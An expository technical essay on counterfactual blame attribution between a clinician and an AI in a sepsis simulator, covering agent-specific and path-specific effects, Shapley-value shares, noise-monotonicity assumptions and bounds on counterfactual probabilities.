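The clinician chooses the second action, $H_1^{\text{alt}}$, in response to the critical patient in the alternative world, but the equations apply it to the patient in the mixed world, who is not critical.

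The clinician's action is also a response to whatever the AI would have recommended for the critical patient. In this example, the AI recommends antibiotics either way. But suppose it had recommended something absurd for the critical patient, and the clinician had taken over as a result. The agent-specific effect would include that response, even though the AI's own recommendations in the mixed world stay as recorded. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed it this way because how a clinician behaves depends partly on how the AI behaves.

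### Two clinicians that path-specific effects cannot tell apart

An analyst could instead try to extend the path-specific effect to two rounds, and there are two obvious ways to do it. Both keep the AI's second recommendation as recorded and let the clinician respond to the patient and the recommendations as they appear. If the clinician accepts the changed recommendation in round 1, the patient still gets the recorded treatment in the withheld version but gets the alternative treatment in the delivered version.

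The clinician who looks only at the patient is a hard case for the withheld version. The patient gets antibiotics in round 1, as recorded, and never becomes critical between the rounds. The clinician therefore sees no reason to take over and accepts again, and the patient dies. The withheld version gives an effect of 0, although the clinician's intervention saved the patient in the alternative world. It always gives 0 for such a clinician, because withholding the alternative treatment also prevents the change in the patient that the clinician would have responded to.

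The delivered version handles this case correctly. The patient gets no treatment and becomes critical, and the clinician saves them, so the effect is 1.

But it fails for a clinician who never overrides. Suppose another patient dies after two rounds of antibiotics, and the analyst changes the first recommendation to vasopressors, which would have cured the patient. In the delivered version, the patient gets vasopressors and lives, so the effect "through the clinician" is 1, even though the clinician accepts every recommendation, as before. In the mixed world, the clinician accepts antibiotics in both rounds, as in the record, so the patient dies and the agent-specific effect is 0.

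| | Total effect | Path-specific, withheld | Path-specific, delivered | Clinician-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who looks only at the patient | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clinician who never overrides | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each path-specific version gives both clinicians the same score, although one saved a patient and the other did nothing. Neither version can distinguish the clinicians because a calculation with only two worlds has a single condition for the patient after round 1. Distinguishing them requires the clinician's response to a patient who has become critical, and the outcome of that response for a patient who hasn't. The agent-specific effect therefore takes the clinician's response from the alternative world and the patient's condition from the mixed one.

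Triantafyllou and colleagues also define a broader kind of path-specific effect that includes a third world, and they prove that agent-specific effects are a special case of it. Agent-specific effects therefore differ from ordinary path-specific effects in the number of worlds they involve, and an analyst who prefers to work with paths can still do so.

### When the clinician's response is not enough on its own

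The two-round example assumed that vasopressors would have worked before the patient became critical. If they help only after blood pressure has collapsed, the patient in the mixed world dies and the clinician-specific effect falls to 0. But in the alternative world, the patient still lives only because the clinician took over.

A high clinician-specific effect means the clinician's different actions would have been enough to save the patient, even if the AI's recommendations had stayed the same. If the effect is low, those actions may still have been necessary, but effective only together with the changed recommendation.

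A high effect also does not show whether the AI's alternative was the better treatment. If that treatment alone would have cured the patient, and the clinician's later actions alone would have done so too, both the total effect and the clinician-specific effect would be 1.

Investigators can check more directly whether the alternative treatment was better in its own right. They make the AI recommend the alternative, keep the clinician's later actions as recorded, and see whether the patient still survives. In the two-round example, the untreated patient becomes critical, the AI recommends antibiotics, and the clinician accepts. If antibiotics can't save a critical patient, the patient dies, so "no treatment" helped only because of the clinician's response.

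*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating harm in systems of AI agents, includes a similar calculation. It removes an event from the record while holding a chosen set of other events at their recorded values. It also calculates what happens when every other agent can respond and compensate, which is closer to the total effect. *MACIE* (2025) replaces all of one agent's actions with samples from a baseline policy and also lets the other agents adapt. That comparison alone cannot show how much of the change came from the other agents adapting.

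The check with fixed actions also has a weakness. A clinician who accepted antibiotics for a weak patient might never accept them for a critical one, so the patient's death in that replay may result from an unrealistic choice. The mixed world has a similar weakness, because the clinician there gives a patient the treatment meant for someone sicker. An inquiry could reasonably run both calculations. If the results differ, the recommendation and the clinician's response either worked only in combination or could each have saved the patient alone.

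### The 2024 experiment on trust

The sepsis experiment in *Agent-Specific Effects* tested how much of an action's effect runs through the other decision-maker at different levels of clinician trust in the AI. Triantafyllou and colleagues generated 100 failed courses of treatment for each setting of the trust parameter. They searched these for single changes with a total effect of at least 0.8 and found 9,197 across all trust levels. They then estimated the clinician-specific effect of each change to the AI's recommendation and the AI-specific effect of each change to the clinician's action.

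At a trust level of 0.6, which the paper describes as large, close to 40% of the AI's selected alternatives had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In these cases, the clinician's different actions would probably have saved the patient even if the AI's recommendations had stayed the same. An investigator who saw only the total effects might have blamed the AI's recommendations for all of these deaths.

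The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero at full trust. The AI-specific effect rose instead, with more of the clinician's selected alternatives above 0.75 and fewer below 0.25. This makes sense because a trusting clinician lets more of the AI's later recommendations reach the patient. The same trends appeared under five other rankings of the variables' possible values. In their later study of 600 failed cases, Triantafyllou and colleagues found a similar pattern with a measure built from agent-specific effects.

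The researchers also calculated path-specific effects for the same alternatives, using the delivered version. The clinician's part fell less and could still be positive at full trust, even though the clinician was accepting every recommendation. Likewise, the AI's part could be positive at zero trust, when the AI's recommendations should make no difference.

The effect at full trust has to be zero because a clinician who never overrides accepts every recommendation in all three worlds, which makes the mixed world identical to the record. This result confirms only that the program follows the definition. The effect sizes at intermediate trust levels, such as the 40% at 0.6, are more informative because the definition alone doesn't determine them.

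### What the experiment leaves out

The 40% is a share of the alternatives that would very probably have prevented the death in failed cases, not of all the AI's recommendations or mistakes. The experiment leaves out weaker alternatives, such as one with a total effect of 0.5, that would matter to many inquiries. The clinician's part in those effects could be larger or smaller. Many of the 9,197 alternatives come from the same patients, so they provide much less evidence than 9,197 separate cases would.

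The failed cases also differ between trust levels. At low trust, the clinician had chosen most of the treatments that failed, and at high trust the AI had chosen most of them. The trend therefore comes from comparing different sets of failures, not the same patients under more and less trusting clinicians.

A bigger limitation is that the trust parameter stands for all the clinician's reasons to override. It sets the same chance of an override in every state, so the simulated clinician is no more likely to override an absurd recommendation than a sensible one. The experiment therefore leaves out the alarmed clinician who motivated the idea. A changed recommendation can affect the simulated clinician's choices only by changing the patient's condition, which changes the treatments the clinician picks in later overrides. The withheld version of the path-specific effect would presumably have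 been zero throughout, which may be why the researchers compared their measure with the delivered version.

Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that agent-specific effects could reveal how far a clinician trusts an AI. But calculating these effects already requires the clinician's policy, including how often the clinician overrides the AI. If that override rate can be estimated from hospital records, it is a simpler measure of trust. The agent-specific effect adds an estimate of how much the clinician's responses matter to patients.

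Even an accurate override rate would not be enough to predict that effect in a hospital. Two clinicians might each override one recommendation in five, one at random and the other whenever a patient becomes critical. If a different recommendation would have made a patient critical, the second clinician would have taken over, while the first would most likely have accepted the next recommendation. The clinician-specific effect could be close to 1 for one and close to 0 for the other.

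## Dividing the effect among the clinician, the AI and the patient's condition

Overriding the AI at step 10 would have changed both the patient's treatment and the later decisions of the AI and the clinician. Triantafyllou and colleagues divide the effect of 0.82 between these two routes. They divide the part through later decisions between the clinician and the AI, and the part through the patient's condition among the rounds after step 10.

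### Separating later decisions from the patient's condition

Dividing the effect requires replaying the case once more. At step 10 the patient gets antibiotics and ventilation, as in the record, but from then on the clinician and the AI both do what they would have done after the override. This is the mixed world of an agent-specific effect, with the clinician and the AI as the chosen agents.

In this replay the patient lives in about 37.4% of draws. The recorded patient died, so the effect through later decisions is 0.374. If the patient also gets vasopressors at step 10, survival rises to 82%. The later actions are the same in both replays, so the remaining 0.446 comes from what the vasopressors do to the patient's condition.

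Let $Y(x, z)$ be the expected outcome, given the record, when the treatment at step 10 is $x$ and the later actions are $z$. Each can be as recorded ($r$) or as in the world with the override ($a$). Adding and subtracting $Y(r,a)$ gives

$$Y(a,a) - Y(r,r) = \underbrace{\left[Y(r,a) - Y(r,r)\right]}_{\text{later decisions}} + \underbrace{\left[Y(a,a) - Y(r,a)\right]}_{\text{patient's condition}}.$$

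The published theorem has a minus sign because it describes the state part backwards. The reverse state-specific effect, $Y(r,a) - Y(a,a)$, starts from the world with the override and takes away the new treatment's influence on the patient, but leaves the later actions in place. Survival falls from 82% to 37.4%, so this effect is −0.446. The total counterfactual effect equals the effect through all later actions minus the reverse state-specific effect:

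$$0.82 = 0.374 - (-0.446).$$

Later decisions therefore account for 45.6% of the effect and the patient's condition for 54.4%. The 54.4% measures what a different treatment at step 10 would have done to the patient. The clinician chose the treatment at that step, so the 54.4% is not the share due to bad luck or the disease.

The theorem follows one that Pearl proved for direct and indirect effects. In a linear system, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so the minus sign becomes a plus and the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. This sum may not hold for a patient who dies once three vital signs are abnormal, because that response is not linear.

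The theorem always holds, because the outcome of the middle replay cancels out whatever its value. An experiment that confirms the theorem therefore checks the program, but doesn't show whether this is the right way to divide the effect.

### Measuring the patient's condition first

An analyst could use a different middle replay, in which the patient gets vasopressors at step 10 and all later actions stay as recorded. The same arithmetic then gives

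$$Y(a,a) - Y(r,r) = \left[Y(a,r) - Y(r,r)\right] + \left[Y(a,a) - Y(a,r)\right],$$

where the patient's condition comes first and later decisions get what is left. This version is older. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces it to a 1992 paper by Robins and Greenland, who asked what fraction of the effect of giving up smoking on heart attacks bypasses high blood pressure. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes "pure" and "total" versions of direct and indirect effects for the same reason: each can be measured against either background.

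The part assigned to later decisions differs between the two orders by

$$Y(a,a) - Y(a,r) - Y(r,a) + Y(r,r),$$

which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls the mediated interaction. It is zero only if the new treatment and the new decisions contribute independently. An example by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, which *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats, shows how large it can be. A drug activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. The drug is useless without the activated protein, and the protein is useless without the drug, so neither route has any effect alone and the whole effect is interaction.

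As in the earlier two-round example, the changed treatment and the later decisions may save the patient only in combination, or either may be enough. The order of measurement then decides which of them gets the whole effect:

| | Later decisions alone | Changed treatment alone | Both | Share of later decisions, measured first | Share of later decisions, measured last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work only together | Dies | Dies | Lives | 0% | 100% |
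| Either is enough | Lives | Lives | Lives | 100% | 0% |

At step 10, the difference between the two orders is $0.446 - Y(a,r)$. If vasopressors with no later changes would have saved the patient in 70% of draws, measuring the patient's condition first leaves 0.12 for later decisions, or 15% of the effect instead of 45.6%. If the figure were 10%, it would leave 0.72, or 88%. Both figures are compatible with a total effect of 0.82 and the 0.374 attributed to later decisions in the other order.

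It seems more natural to judge the choice of treatment at step 10 by first asking whether vasopressors would have worked if nobody had changed course later. The published order is suited to finding out whether other decisions could have rescued the patient despite that choice. An investigator can avoid choosing between the orders by reporting the survival rates from both middle replays. Averaging the two orders would give a single pair of shares, but it would hide whether the routes work separately or only together.

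### Sharing the later decisions between the clinician and the AI

The same problem arises in dividing the 0.374 between the clinician and the AI. The program can calculate one effect for the clinician's later actions alone and another for the AI's, but the two may not add up to the effect for both. Across the 8,728 life-saving alternatives that Triantafyllou and colleagues found in 600 failed cases, the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95%.

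Here they do average over the orders. The Shapley value, a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for games in which players cooperate, lets the contributors join one at a time, notes what each adds on joining, and averages over all possible orders. Let $E_C$ be the clinician-specific effect, $E_A$ the AI-specific effect and $E_{CA}$ the effect through both. With two decision-makers there are two orders, so the scores are

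$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}E_C + \tfrac{1}{2}(E_{CA} - E_A), \qquad \phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}E_A + \tfrac{1}{2}(E_{CA} - E_C).$$

Adding them gives $E_{CA}$. The case for this rule rests on four properties, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the joint effect.
- Invariance: a decision-maker who adds nothing to any group scores zero.
- Symmetry: decision-makers who add equal amounts to every group get equal scores.
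- Contribution monotonicity: a score depends only on what the decision-maker adds to each group, and it can't be lower in a model where those additions are at least as large.

A 1985 theorem by H. P. Young shows that no other rule has all four. Efficiency is attractive when an inquiry's shares should add up to 100%. But together with symmetry, it means that if the patient lives only when both the clinician and the AI act differently, each gets half the credit, even if one had far more authority.

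At step 10, the AI's later recommendations get a larger score than the clinician's later actions. The paper's 73.5% figure for the clinician's blame combines those actions with the part of the effect attributed to the patient's state. This implies that the clinician's later actions account for about 19% of the total effect (a probability of roughly 0.157) and the AI's recommendations for 26.5% (roughly 0.217).

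Subtracting one formula from the other gives $\phi_A - \phi_C = E_A - E_C$, so the AI's later recommendations alone would have saved the patient in about six more draws out of 100 than the clinician's later actions alone. But the scores don't determine how often either would have done so. The individual rates could be 6% for the AI and zero for the clinician, with most rescues requiring both, or 37% and 31%, with either one usually enough. An inquiry would draw different lessons from these two cases, so it needs the individual effects as well as the scores.

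As in the 2024 experiment, the clinician's average score fell and the AI's rose as trust increased. At full trust, the clinician's score is zero by the invariance axiom, so all of the effect that passes through later decisions is attributed to the AI.

The calculation grows quickly with the number of decision-makers, because it needs an effect for every possible group of them. Two decision-makers form three groups, and ten form 1,023. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest sampling methods that need far fewer groups and still produce scores that add up to the total effect.

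### A disobedient actor and a changed instruction

The gridworld experiment, with a language model as the planner and two agents as the actors, shows how the same total effect can be divided differently. In the recorded run, each actor earned 180 points for bringing its pink object to the pink delivery point. On the way, the actors lost a random number of points for crossing coloured cells, with a much smaller penalty when an actor's object matched the colour of the cell.

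In the replay, one actor disobeys and picks up a green object. The planner receives this information and sends the actor to the green delivery point, where the object earns 150 points. One such replay scored 199.0, compared with 183.2 in the recorded run. The actor earned 30 fewer points on delivery, but it lost 45 fewer points on coloured cells and the run ended two moves sooner.

Either half of this change alone would have made the result worse. If the actor had kept the pink object and walked the green route, it would have lost 30 to 50 points on each of the four green cells. In the record, it lost 25 on each of four pink cells. If it had carried the green object along the pink route, it would have lost 70 points on each pink cell with the same luck. The effect through later decisions is therefore negative, and so is the effect of changing the object while keeping later actions as recorded.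 The total effect is positive, so it can't be the sum of these two. Triantafyllou and colleagues use this case to show why their theorem needs the reverse effect.

Percentages are also little use here, because later decisions made a negative contribution and the state part is therefore more than 100% of the total effect. The same can happen with a patient if the new treatment works but the decisions that follow it would have harmed anyone still on the old one.

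The Shapley value assigns the disobedient actor all of the effect that passes through later decisions. The other actor gets none because it behaves the same either way. The planner did respond, but it also gets none because its instructions can't move an object unless an actor carries them out.

When the researchers changed the planner's instruction instead, the whole effect passed through the actor's response and the state part was zero. The planner again scored zero, even though the change was to its own instruction.

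This happens because of how the model records obedience. When a gridworld actor follows an instruction, the model records the actor's own movements, but when the simulated clinician follows the AI, the model records "accept" and the treatment still counts as the AI's action. If the model had instead recorded the treatment the patient received as the clinician's action, the AI's later recommendations would have scored zero at step 10 too, and the clinician would have had the full 0.374, even though nothing about the patient, the clinician or the AI would be different. Investigators who want to compare a person's share with an AI's therefore have to decide, before running any replay, whether an accepted recommendation counts as the person's action or the AI's.

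### Dividing the state part among the rounds

To find out when the patient's condition mattered, Triantafyllou and colleagues adapt a measure from *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020). The measure separates what a variable adds from what it inherits. Suppose train A is late, train B waits for it, and train C waits for B. B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay is only the delay B adds to what it inherited from A. C's delay might have fallen by much more if B had run on time despite A, but the intrinsic contribution doesn't measure that effect.

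A variable's own contribution in the equations is its noise. Janzing and colleagues interpret the measure as the result of redrawing a variable's noise while keeping its equation, so that train B has a different mishap but still waits for A. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) defines direct and indirect effects similarly, by changing the noise but not the equations.

For the sepsis case, let $D$ be the outcome after the override minus the outcome in the middle replay, calculated separately for each draw of the noise. $D$ is 1 if the patient lives only with the vasopressors, −1 if the patient lives only without them, and 0 if they make no difference. Its average is the state part, 0.446. The program reveals the noise one round at a time and measures how much of the variance of $D$ each round removes. The score for round $k$ is

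$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid \tau, U_{<k})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(D \mid \tau, U_{\le k})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(D \mid \tau)} \times \mathbb{E}\left[D \mid \tau\right],$$

where $U_{<k}$ is the noise from all rounds before $k$ and $U_{\le k}$ also includes round $k$.

In a made-up case, $D$ is 1 in half the draws and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.25. Learning the noise in round 11 changes the chance that $D$ is 1 to either 40% or 60%, which lowers the variance to 0.24. Learning the noise in round 12 as well determines $D$, which lowers the variance to 0. Round 11 therefore removes 4% of the original variance and round 12 removes 96%. If the state part is 0.5, round 11's share of it is 0.02 and round 12's is 0.48.

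At step 10, nearly all of the state part goes to step 13. Knowing what the patient's condition would have been at step 13 removes almost all the uncertainty about how much the vasopressors' effect on the patient would have mattered. Knowing it for steps 11 and 12 helps much less.

To test the scores, the researchers kept the 437 alternatives that came four to ten rounds before the end of the case, had a state part of at least 0.1 in either direction and left some variance to explain. They measured how unevenly the scores were spread across states with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, and found that a few states usually accounted for most of the total. An investigator could then focus on the patient's likely condition in those few rounds.

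It is doubtful that those rounds are also the most important causes. Suppose vasopressors at step 10 are certain to raise this patient's blood pressure in the next round, the patient would die without that rise, and survival then depends on luck at step 13. Step 13 gets the entire score, and the rise in blood pressure gets nothing because it was certain. If no round involved luck, $D$ would have no variance and every round would score zero, however many lives the treatment saved.

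The gridworld has a milder version of this. The disobedient actor crosses four green cells that contribute about equally to the expected gain, since neither the average penalty nor the average discount for carrying a green object changes from cell to cell. The scores still fall from one cell to the next because the possible penalties are more spread out at the earlier ones.

Janzing and colleagues anticipate a similar objection. They argue that if a train is late on average, the timetable is wrong, while large variation in its delays points to trouble in running the train, and that the two problems deserve separate study. That is a good reason to measure variation when variation is the problem, but a weaker reason to divide an average effect, such as the 0.446, in proportion to variance.

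Revealing the noise in order of time also favours later rounds. If the patient survives only when two independent rounds both go well, each with a probability of one half, revealing the earlier round removes a third of the variance and revealing the later one removes two-thirds, even though their roles are identical. Janzing and colleagues normally average over all orders to avoid such differences, but they make an exception for processes like this one, which have a natural order in time.

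The noise for a round also includes chance in that round's decisions, such as whether the clinician overrode the AI. A high score for step 13 may therefore reflect uncertainty about the decision as well as the patient's condition. If a hospital recorded the patient's condition only every third round, a single entry would also include the contributions of the unrecorded rounds before it. The scores are most useful for showing where more information would help. A reviewer with limited time should look closely at what happened around step 13, but should not conclude that the case was decided there.

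### Turning the replays into an explanation

Few people outside the field could use a list of scores with names like "reverse state-specific effect". For step 10, describing the replays in plain sentences would be clearer and would avoid the dispute over the order of measurement. If the patient had received vasopressors at step 10, they would have had an 82% chance of being alive at the recorded time of death. If the treatment at step 10 had stayed the same, but the later decisions had been the ones that would have followed vasopressors, the chance would have been 37%.

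A language model can write such explanations and choose which replays to run. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, which does this for simulated cars. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, the language model gets a written description of the scene. It can then query the simulator to change what a vehicle does from a given moment, add or remove a vehicle, or look up what a vehicle was doing. After each result it drafts an explanation and chooses another query, for up to ten rounds, before writing a final answer.

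In one scenario, car B cuts in front of car A and slows down to turn, and car A changes lanes. When the model removes car B, car A stays in its lane. The model then puts car B back and makes car A stay in its lane, and car A loses speed. The resulting explanation is that car A changed lanes to avoid being held up. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1's explanation was that car B had moved ahead and created space.

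To use AXIS on the sepsis case, someone would have to replace its simulator. AXIS returns to a chosen moment and simulates forward from there, but it doesn't infer the noise from the record, so its output would be an ordinary forecast.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS on ten driving scenarios with five language models, comparing each model's explanations with and without the simulator. Another language model, Claude 3.5, rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on correctness, measured against an expert's explanation, and on qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness. It then used the explanations to predict the car's goal and next action. In their 2025 preprint, this was a multiple-choice task with four options.

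| Model | Correctness | Preference | Goal predicted | Next action predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 2.81 → 2.36 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 3.19 → 3.15 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

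Correctness improved for every model, but preference and the judge's accuracy in predicting the next action fell for three of the five. The prediction rates have standard errors of about ten percentage points, so many of these changes could be due to chance. With no explanation, the judge correctly predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions.

The comparison also gives AXIS an advantage. For each question, the researchers reported the draft that the same judge had rated best for correctness and preference combined. The best of several drafts will tend to beat a single attempt even if the simulator adds nothing. No people took part, and the judge often gave lower ratings to explanations that left out exact times and distances, an omission that people may not mind.

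AXIS performed worst when another driver behaved irrationally or a vehicle was hidden from view. The language models never simulated irrational driving, apparently because they treated every driver as sensible. The sepsis AI's training led it to undervalue vasopressors, but a language model that treated its recommendation at step 10 as sound might never run the replay with the override.

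## Why the records do not fix one answer

In the earlier example, 40% of patients survive on treatment A and 70% on treatment B. Under a model that places every patient on one scale of resilience, a patient who died on A would have survived on B with a probability of 50%. Another model fits the same two survival rates but puts that probability at 100%.

Suppose that A and B are antibiotics and that the patient's bacteria determine which works. In 60 of every 100 patients only B works, in 30 only A works, and in the other 10 either drug works. As before, 40 patients survive on A and 70 on B. But B would have saved everyone who dies on A. In the equations, a patient still survives on A if $U$ exceeds 0.6, but now survives on B if $U$ is below 0.7.

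A third model gives each patient separate, independent luck on each treatment. The table shows how 100 patients divide under the three models.

| | Survive on both | Only on A | Only on B | On neither | Chance that a patient who died on A would have lived on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scale of resilience | 40 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Independent luck | 28 | 12 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| Different bacteria | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 | 100% |

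At most 40 of the 70 patients who survive on B would also survive on A, so at least 30 of the 60 who die on A would survive on B. The answer could therefore be anything from 50% to 100%.

The middle row also shows that the expert witness who quoted B's general survival rate of 70% was correct if a death on A gives no information about how the patient would have done on B. If resilience is a single scale, that figure is too high.

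### Why a perfect trial leaves the range open

A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix it to a single value. The two survival rates are identifiable from a randomised trial, and a larger trial would measure them more precisely. But each patient receives only one treatment, so the trial shows how many patients survive on A and how many on B, but not how many would survive whichever treatment they received. The three models differ only in that last number. Doctors can't measure it by trying both treatments on the same patient, as they could with two headache pills on different days, because the outcome here is death.

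The same problem exists for longer courses of treatment. Oberst and Sontag show that several structural causal models can fit a completely specified Markov decision process and still give different counterfactual outcomes. Triantafyllou and colleagues note that agent-specific effects would not be identifiable even with data from interventions.

How wide the range is depends on how often patients die on the treatment they received. If a share $d$ of patients dies on A and a share $q$ survives on B, the chance that a patient who died on A would have lived on B lies between

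$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-q}{d}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \min\left(1,\; \frac{q}{d}\right).$$

If A saves only 5% of patients and B saves 70%, the chance that a patient who died on A would have survived on B is between 68% and 74%. Nearly everyone dies on A, so we learn little about a patient from a death on A. If A saves 65% and B still saves 70%, the range is 14% to 100%. Inquiries tend to concentrate on unexpected deaths, for which survival rates narrow the range least.

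More detailed records can narrow the range. Suppose half the patients are mildly ill and half severely ill, with the same survival rates as in the earlier ward. Mildly ill patients survive 60% of the time on A and 90% on B, and severely ill patients 20% on A and 50% on B. Overall, 40% would still survive on A and 70% on B. But a mildly ill patient who died on A would have lived on B with a probability between 75% and 100%, and a severely ill one with a probability between 37.5% and 62.5%. If the chart also identified the bacteria, it might show whether that particular patient would have lived on B.

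### Ranking the outcomes

To get a single number, analysts have to add an assumption that excludes most of the models. With two treatments and two outcomes, the usual choice is monotonicity, which means that if B has the higher survival rate, nobody who survives on A would have died on B. This excludes the 30 patients in the last row of the table who survive only on A, leaving 50% as the only possible answer. For a death on the worse treatment, monotonicity always gives the lowest value in the range.

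Oberst and Sontag call the assumption plausible but untestable. A clinician could reasonably doubt that it is plausible, because a drug that saves more patients than the alternative may still kill someone who is allergic to it.

The estimate of 82% for step 10 relies on noise monotonicity, a version of monotonicity for variables with more than two values. The analyst ranks the possible values of each variable and assumes that, for any fixed values of the variable's causes, a higher noise value never gives a lower-ranked outcome. Once the analyst has chosen the rankings, every counterfactual probability has a single value.

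The analyst can't tell from the data whether the rankings are right, however many patient records there are. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that a model with this property can reproduce any Markov decision process, whichever rankings the analyst chooses, so the assumption restricts only the counterfactual answers.

The choice matters even in a single round. In the earlier example, a patient moves to a bad, middling or good state with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% on ventilation, and 10%, 20% and 70% on vasopressors. The recorded patient was on ventilation and moved to the middling state. With the states ranked from bad to good, vasopressors would have led to the good state with a probability of two-thirds.

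Ranking the states middling, bad, good also reproduces all six probabilities. The recorded noise value then lies between 0 and 0.3. On vasopressors, values below 0.2 give the middling state and values from 0.2 to 0.3 give the bad one, so the good state is no longer possible.

Nobody would choose the second ranking for three states with these names, but the sepsis simulator has up to 1,440 states, and it isn't obvious whether a patient with low blood pressure and normal glucose should rank above one with normal blood pressure and very low glucose. The clinician's nine possible actions also need a ranking, although treatments have no natural order from low to high. Each ranking also has to hold for every patient and every treatment. If a stroke of bad luck harms ventilated patients but doesn't affect others, a single ranking may be unable to represent it.

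### Counterfactual stability and the Gumbel-max model

Oberst and Sontag give their own four-state example, in which one ranking makes it certain that the patient would have moved to state 3 and another makes it certain that the patient would have moved to state 4. The first result is odd because the replayed patient ends up in state 3 instead of the recorded state, state 2, even though the new treatment makes state 3 less likely and leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged.

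They proposed a condition, counterfactual stability, that excludes such results. Let $p_i$ be the probability of the recorded state under the recorded treatment and $p_i'$ its probability under the alternative. The replay may move the patient to a different state $j$ only if

$$\frac{p_j'}{p_j} > \frac{p_i'}{p_i}.$$

A patient could have ended up in a different state only if the alternative treatment raised the odds of that state relative to the recorded one. In the three-state example, vasopressors multiply the probability of the good state by 1.4, the middling state by two-thirds and the bad state by one-half. A patient recorded as middling could therefore have stayed middling or moved to the good state, but not to the bad one.

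Stability excludes some answers without selecting one. The Gumbel-max model does select one, and it satisfies the condition. It chooses the next state by the rule

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_s \left\{ \log P(s \mid S_t, A_t) + G_s \right\},$$

where each $G_s$ is an independent draw from a bell-like distribution with a long right tail, named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel. An equivalent picture is a race with one runner for each possible next state. A runner's time is random but tends to be shorter if the state is more probable, and the patient moves to the state whose runner finishes first. A new treatment makes some runners faster and others slower, while each keeps the luck it had.

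In the three-state example, this model gives the good state a probability of about 35%, roughly half its probability under the ranking from bad to good.

With two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity, so a clinician who worries about the allergic patient can raise the same objection. A clinician could also object that the Gumbel-max model makes an independent random draw for each state. Low blood pressure with normal glucose is almost the same condition as low blood pressure with slightly raised glucose, so a clinician would expect whatever pushes a patient towards one of these states to push them towards the other as well.

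### What the robustness tests covered

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong ranking in an environment whose equations they had written. Six software agents cross a small network, moving up, down or straight ahead at each step, and they succeed if two reach each of the three end points. The researchers collected 500 failed runs and found 854 alternative actions with a total effect of at least 0.75. For each action, they calculated the agent-specific effects correctly, then again with deliberate errors.

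One set of errors concerned the agents' policies. Each agent makes a random move with a fixed probability, and the researchers replaced that probability with a wrong one. The estimates were still reasonably good when the probability was off by up to five percentage points. A wrong ranking of the three moves could distort the estimates much more. An investigator can correct a wrong probability by observing the agents for longer, but not a wrong ranking.

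The exception was the exact reverse of the correct ranking, which produced relatively small errors. This follows from the definition, though the paper calls it interesting. Reversing a ranking only relabels good luck as bad, and a model that uses $1-U$ in place of $U$ gives the same outcomes. Three moves therefore have six rankings but only three different models, depending on which move is in the middle. The remaining error presumably came from estimating each effect with 100 draws. The good result for the reversed ranking is therefore not evidence that the method tolerates mistakes.

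The sepsis simulator specifies only probabilities, so nobody knows the true equations. The researchers could check only whether changing the rankings altered the results. The trends in the average effects held under the five random alternative rankings they tried.

The stability of the sepsis averages supports the finding about trust because these averages could have changed with the ranking. They cover only failed cases, where models that fit the probabilities can disagree. In the example of A and B, the average over patients who died on A can be anything from 50% to 100%. Over all recorded cases, every model that fits the probabilities gives the same average, so the stability of that average would not be evidence.

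An average doesn't support a verdict on one patient. An override might have saved 80 of 100 patients under one ranking and a different set of 80 under another. The average would be the same, but the verdict could change for as many as 40 patients. To test the 82%, an investigator would have to replay the case at step 10 under many rankings and report how much the result varies. Most random rankings would be clinically absurd, so it would be better to ask several intensive-care doctors to rank the states by severity and see whether their disagreements change the answer.

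### Limits that hold for every compatible model

An analyst can also report the lowest and highest answers that any compatible model gives, instead of choosing one model. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) does this for the transitions of a Markov decision process.

The four groups in the table of 100 patients cover every way a patient could respond to two treatments, and a model is a choice of how many patients belong in each group. With more states and treatments, a response type lists the next state for every combination of current state and treatment. Searching all possible mixtures of types would find the limits, but with 1,440 states and eight treatments, the number of types has more than 36,000 digits. Lally and colleagues prove that the search always reduces to short formulas. Without further assumptions, these are the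 limits given above, where $d$ is the probability of the recorded transition and $q$ is the probability of the outcome in question under the alternative.

Their toy example has three states and a single action. From state 0, the system moves to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. From state 1, it moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. The record shows a move from state 0 to state 1. The question is where the system would have gone if it had started in state 1.

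The nominal (ordinary) probability of reaching state 2 is 0.6. But the recorded move happens in only 40 of 100 draws of the noise, and the 60 draws that lead from state 1 to state 2 could include all of those 40 or none of them. The record and the probabilities together therefore allow any counterfactual probability from 0 to 1.

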